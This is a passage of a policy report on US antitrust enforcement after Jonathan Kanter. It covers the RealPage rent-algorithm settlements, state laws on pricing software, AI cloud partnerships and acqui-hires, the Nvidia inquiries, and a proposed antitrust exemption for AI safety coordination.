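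The most serious weakness concerns the pricing rules. The American Antitrust Institute gives the example of software that recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord could then safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice, and no confidential data would be needed. The redesigned features make such advice easier to reject, but the settlement doesn't stop RealPage from giving it. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the deal a "sham settlement" because companies can also fix prices using public data.

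### Approval and the landlord settlements

The government reviewed eight public comments and kept the terms. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 1 May that the government had told the court the deal fully resolved the problem. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). His approval does not show that the critics are wrong, because a judge reviewing an antitrust settlement decides only whether it falls within a reasonable range, not whether it is the best available.

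At least five of the six landlords have also settled with the federal government:

| Company | Settlement filed | Head of the Division |
|---|---|---|
| Cortland | 7 January 2025 | Doha Mekki (acting) |
| Greystar | 8 August 2025 | Gail Slater |
| RealPage | 24 November 2025 | Gail Slater |
| LivCor | 23 December 2025 | Gail Slater |
| Willow Bridge | 6 July 2026 | Stanley Woodward (temporary charge) |
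| Pinnacle | 4 September 2026 | Stanley Woodward (temporary charge) |

Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, was the largest of these landlords. It agreed to stop using software that relies on competitors' confidential data, and the judge approved its settlement in March 2026, according to Courthouse News.

The policy on confidential data therefore outlasted Slater. The settlements filed after she left are in some ways stricter than RealPage's. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, cannot use outside software trained on other landlords' data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for its settlement. The company also cannot seek or use competitors' confidential data when setting rents, which closes the gap for information that landlords enter themselves. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for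 Pinnacle describes the same restrictions. But both agreements came out of the lawsuit Kanter started, so they show the department finishing his case rather than looking for new ones.

In March 2025, under Slater, the Division filed a statement of interest in another algorithmic pricing dispute, a private lawsuit in Illinois in which doctors and hospitals accused health insurers of using the company MultiPlan to hold down payments. The Division repeated Kanter's argument that competitors can act together through a shared algorithm even if each keeps some freedom over the final price.

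### States and private lawsuits

Renters have obtained far more money than the federal government did. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025.

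States that joined the federal lawsuit are still pursuing claims against RealPage. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states nothing to litigate, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Nine of the states settled with Greystar for $7 million and with LivCor for the same amount, and the court approved the LivCor settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

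Other attorneys general have brought their own cases. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. They could not seek compensation for residents, because the class settlements had already resolved those claims. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District's case against RealPage and several landlords.

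Some states have also passed laws that go further than the federal settlement. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners, whether or not the data is confidential. RealPage sued the next month, arguing that a ban covering advice based on public data violates its right to free speech. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It applies to every industry, covers public as well as confidential competitor data, and makes it harder for defendants to get antitrust lawsuits dismissed early. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban on rent-setting algorithms, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025.

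## AI partnerships and Kanter's effect on the AI market

AI partnerships were the least developed part of Kanter's agenda. In these deals, a large technology company gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution without buying it outright. Kanter warned about them but never challenged one in court. His successors have opened inquiries into several but do not appear to have sued over any of them.

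### Why partnerships worry enforcers

Training a leading AI model costs more than most start-ups can raise, so developers have turned to cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three of the largest deals. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

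Some of that money goes back to the investor. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which matched Amazon's first investment. This "circular spending", as FTC staff call it, lowers the investor's risk and gives it a long-term customer. Switching to another supplier can be slow and expensive. Amazon's AI chips are available only through its cloud and need their own software, so a developer that relies on them would have to rewrite code to leave. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and seems to have still been moving in December 2020.

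Investing in an AI developer may also teach Microsoft, Amazon and Google a great deal about a competitor, because all three build their own AI models. FTC staff found that one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another provider's internal documents described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before offering it through its partner's cloud.

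Partnerships may also hurt other AI developers, because a cloud provider that owns part of one AI company has a reason to favour it when chips are scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, but the document does not show that its partnership was the cause.

An investor that buys an AI developer outright usually has to report the deal beforehand under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which gives the antitrust agencies time to sue. The law generally does not cover purchases of non-voting shares, the kind that Amazon and Google reportedly held in Anthropic. It also exempts many smaller purchases. In an earlier study, the FTC counted 616 unreported acquisitions by the five biggest technology companies between 2010 and 2019.

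In 2024 large companies began using another kind of deal, often called an "acqui-hire". The buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its founders and leading researchers, but the start-up continues to exist. Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Inflection's former chief executive became head of Microsoft's AI business.

The main argument for partnerships is that they fund competition. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars to challenge Google, and few investors could supply both the money and the chips. Anthropic made a similar point when it objected to forcing Google to sell its stake. This is a good argument against banning such investments, but a weaker one for allowing exclusive contracts or access to a competitor's plans. Anthropic's situation also suggests that the terms matter more than the investment itself. Anthropic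 had money from two competing cloud companies and depended less on either than OpenAI did on Microsoft, then its exclusive cloud provider.

### What became of the inquiries

| Matter | Agency | Kanter's role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's business practices | Antitrust Division | Began during his tenure | Still open |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | FTC | None; Lina Khan's agency took the lead | No public result |
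| Joint statement with European and British authorities | Both US agencies | Signed it with Khan and two others | No binding effect |
| Study of cloud partnerships | FTC | None; Khan's initiative | Finished in January 2025 |
| Google and Character.AI | Antitrust Division | Unclear; first reported under Slater | No public result |
| Nvidia and Groq | Antitrust Division | None; the deal came after he left | Still open |
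| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Antitrust Division | None; the deal came after he left | Under review before completion |

In June 2024, the Division and the FTC divided responsibility for antitrust inquiries into the largest AI companies. The Division would lead on Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The New York Times' *U.S. clears way for antitrust inquiries of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024). The newspaper cited two unnamed sources, and both agencies declined to comment. The FTC was also looking at Microsoft's deal with Inflection, according to press reports cited in SiliconANGLE's *US regulators reportedly set stage for antitrust probes into Nvidia* (2024).

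The agreement limited what Kanter could do because it gave the FTC responsibility for the largest AI partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. That month he said that authorities had to act "with urgency" on AI and that both agencies were interested in acqui-hires, according to Mintz's *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight* (2024).

On 23 July Kanter and Khan issued a joint statement with the heads of competition policy at the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), they warned that a few companies could control chips, computing power, data and expertise, and that companies that were already powerful could extend their dominance into AI. They promised to check that partnerships were not "sidestepping merger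 enforcement", but accepted that some would do no harm.

The statement gave the agencies no new powers, and each remained free to reach its own decisions. By January 2025 the British authority had closed its inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

#### The FTC's study

The FTC began its study of AI partnerships in January 2024, before the agencies divided the work. It used its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. Its staff published the results on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The staff identified possible harms to competition but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

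Khan put the concerns more strongly than her staff did, saying in the FTC press release that partnerships could tie developers to one supplier, keep essential resources from start-ups and expose confidential information. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argues instead that the agency looked for harm and found nothing disturbing. Both claims go beyond the evidence. The study covered only five companies, so it could not show how the deals affected the rest of the market, and its failure to find a violation does not show that the deals were lawful.

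Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became FTC chair days later, voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that AI might be the biggest threat yet to the large technology companies, and that the FTC had to stop those companies from protecting themselves by controlling AI developers. The FTC under Ferguson does not appear to have brought a case based on the study.

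#### Licensing and hiring deals

The Division's first publicly reported inquiry into an acqui-hire came under Slater. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported in May 2025 that officials had recently told Google they were examining whether it had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid merger review. Under the August 2024 agreement, the start-up's founders and some of its researchers joined Google, and Google received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. The deal let existing investors sell their shares at a price that valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion.

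Google replied that it owned no part of Character.AI, which remained a separate company. That answers only part of the government's concern, because a start-up that loses its founders may stop being a serious competitor even if it stays independent. The Division can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the deal did not have to be reported. The inquiry was at an early stage, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

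A similar deal led the Division to look at Nvidia again. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, puts the deal at $20 billion, while The News International's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (2026) puts it at $17 billion.

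The Division opened an inquiry soon after the announcement, so probably while Slater was still in charge, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported that the Division could seek fines but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Even a successful case might cost Nvidia money without giving Groq back its staff. The licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so the government would have to show that the arrangement worked like a merger.

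#### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The Division's wider investigation of Nvidia has continued through changes of president and Division leadership. According to Stan, it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether the company pressured customers. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, also described the investigation as continuing in October 2026. It is the clearest example of Kanter's successors keeping open an AI investigation from his time, but it has produced no public accusation after more than two years.

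In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. The Division is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for instance, make models that run on its own chips easier to find or use than models built for competitors' chips. The company has promised to keep the platform open.

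This deal gives the Division a better chance to act than the Groq deal did, because it is an ordinary acquisition that Nvidia does not expect to complete until the first half of 2027. The Division can sue before the deal closes if it objects, but its leaders are more sceptical of merger challenges than Kanter was. *Trump administration's antitrust agenda becomes clearer with Slater's exit* (Vasant and Marx, 2026) reported a widespread perception that Slater's departure would make the Division more tolerant of corporate power.

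Seyfferth (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported in November that three Justice Department matters, including one antitrust matter, could affect Nvidia. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that senior Democrats in Congress began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

#### Payment for writers and publishers

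Neither agency has publicly taken up Kanter's warning that AI companies could gain too much buying power over writers and artists. Publishers have made related claims, but in 2026 Judge Mehta dismissed three lawsuits over Google's unpaid use of their work in AI. The plaintiffs were two newspaper publishers, the education company Chegg, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Singh (2026) argues in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that a government case based on Google's power as a buyer could avoid some of the problems that defeated these lawsuits. No court has yet tested that version of Kanter's argument.

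### The request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competing companies could coordinate. AI companies have since taken the idea to Congress and federal regulators.

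Any company can slow its own AI development without permission. But an agreement among competitors to delay new models limits what customers can buy, and a court could find that it violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act even if the companies are worried about safety. The argument for an exemption is that a developer pausing alone may lose customers and staff to competitors without making the world much safer.

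On 15 September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted an exemption while also asking for new regulation. He argued that regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration has since described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

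Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a "ruse" but propose a way for companies to hold safety talks without an exemption.

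Ferguson's concern applies most strongly to a broad exemption, which could let today's leading developers protect their positions while appearing responsible. The danger Amodei described may still be real. A narrower arrangement might be easier to defend, since companies can share warnings about security flaws without agreeing on when to release their products. The Division already has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although they could still face private lawsuits.

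### The AI market in late 2026

AI developers compete intensely for users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because monthly counts include less frequent users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models.

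Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run, add to the competition. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in December. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Computing power is more concentrated than the market for AI models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold in a year. This growth may ease shortages, but developers will remain dependent if they still rent from the same few companies.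 Kanter's concern about computing power therefore still looks justified, even though competition between models is stronger than he feared.

Antitrust enforcement can explain only a little of this. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so most of its growth came before the Google search remedies took effect in February 2026. American enforcement did not create China's open-weight developers, and the Nvidia investigation has not led to an order that would change the supply of chips.

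Kanter's agenda may have had some smaller effects. The ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini may give other chatbots a better chance of being placed on phones, although Gemini has continued to grow. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, a decision Reuters linked to antitrust scrutiny. The FTC and European authorities deserve more credit for that than Kanter because they were examining the partnership.

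Antitrust enforcement may also have encouraged acqui-hires, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires a few key staff instead of buying it outright. If so, some deals changed form but still removed a competitor. However, acqui-hires can also be faster and cheaper than acquisitions, so fear of antitrust review may not have been the main reason for them.

The growth of chatbots helped persuade Judge Mehta to let Google keep paying for default placement, which is a clearer effect than antitrust enforcement has had on AI.

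### Verdicts on Kanter

Kanter's supporters judge him mainly by his cases. In *Economic Liberties Congratulates Assistant Attorney General Kanter on His Leadership and Service* (2024), the American Economic Liberties Project said he had made the Division "an enforcer fit for the modern economy". The group listed the Google search victory and the RealPage lawsuit among his achievements but did not mention AI directly. It also gave him full credit for the search victory, although the first Trump administration had filed that case.

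When Kanter left office, Godoy reported that some lawyers and business groups criticized him and Khan for abandoning the more limited approach to antitrust of the previous four decades. They objected to his enforcement in general, not to his views on AI. A newer criticism comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Pearl (2026), in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, argues that remedies can weaken American technology companies against China, so security experts should assess the consequences before the government commits to a case. Kanter had rejected the idea that protecting large companies at home helps the country abroad, but his position does not rule out a security review of a particular remedy.

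Bill Baer, who led the Division under President Obama, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. They had applied this point to AI a year earlier in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025), which called for a forward-looking competition policy.

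The Google search case is good evidence for making rules in advance, since more than five years passed between the lawsuit and the first remedies. But officials writing such rules must guess which conduct will matter. In 2024, for example, a rule aimed at cloud companies' investments might have missed acqui-hires. Kanter and Slater both preferred enforcement to regulation, but neither found a way to get court decisions quickly enough to keep up with the AI industry.
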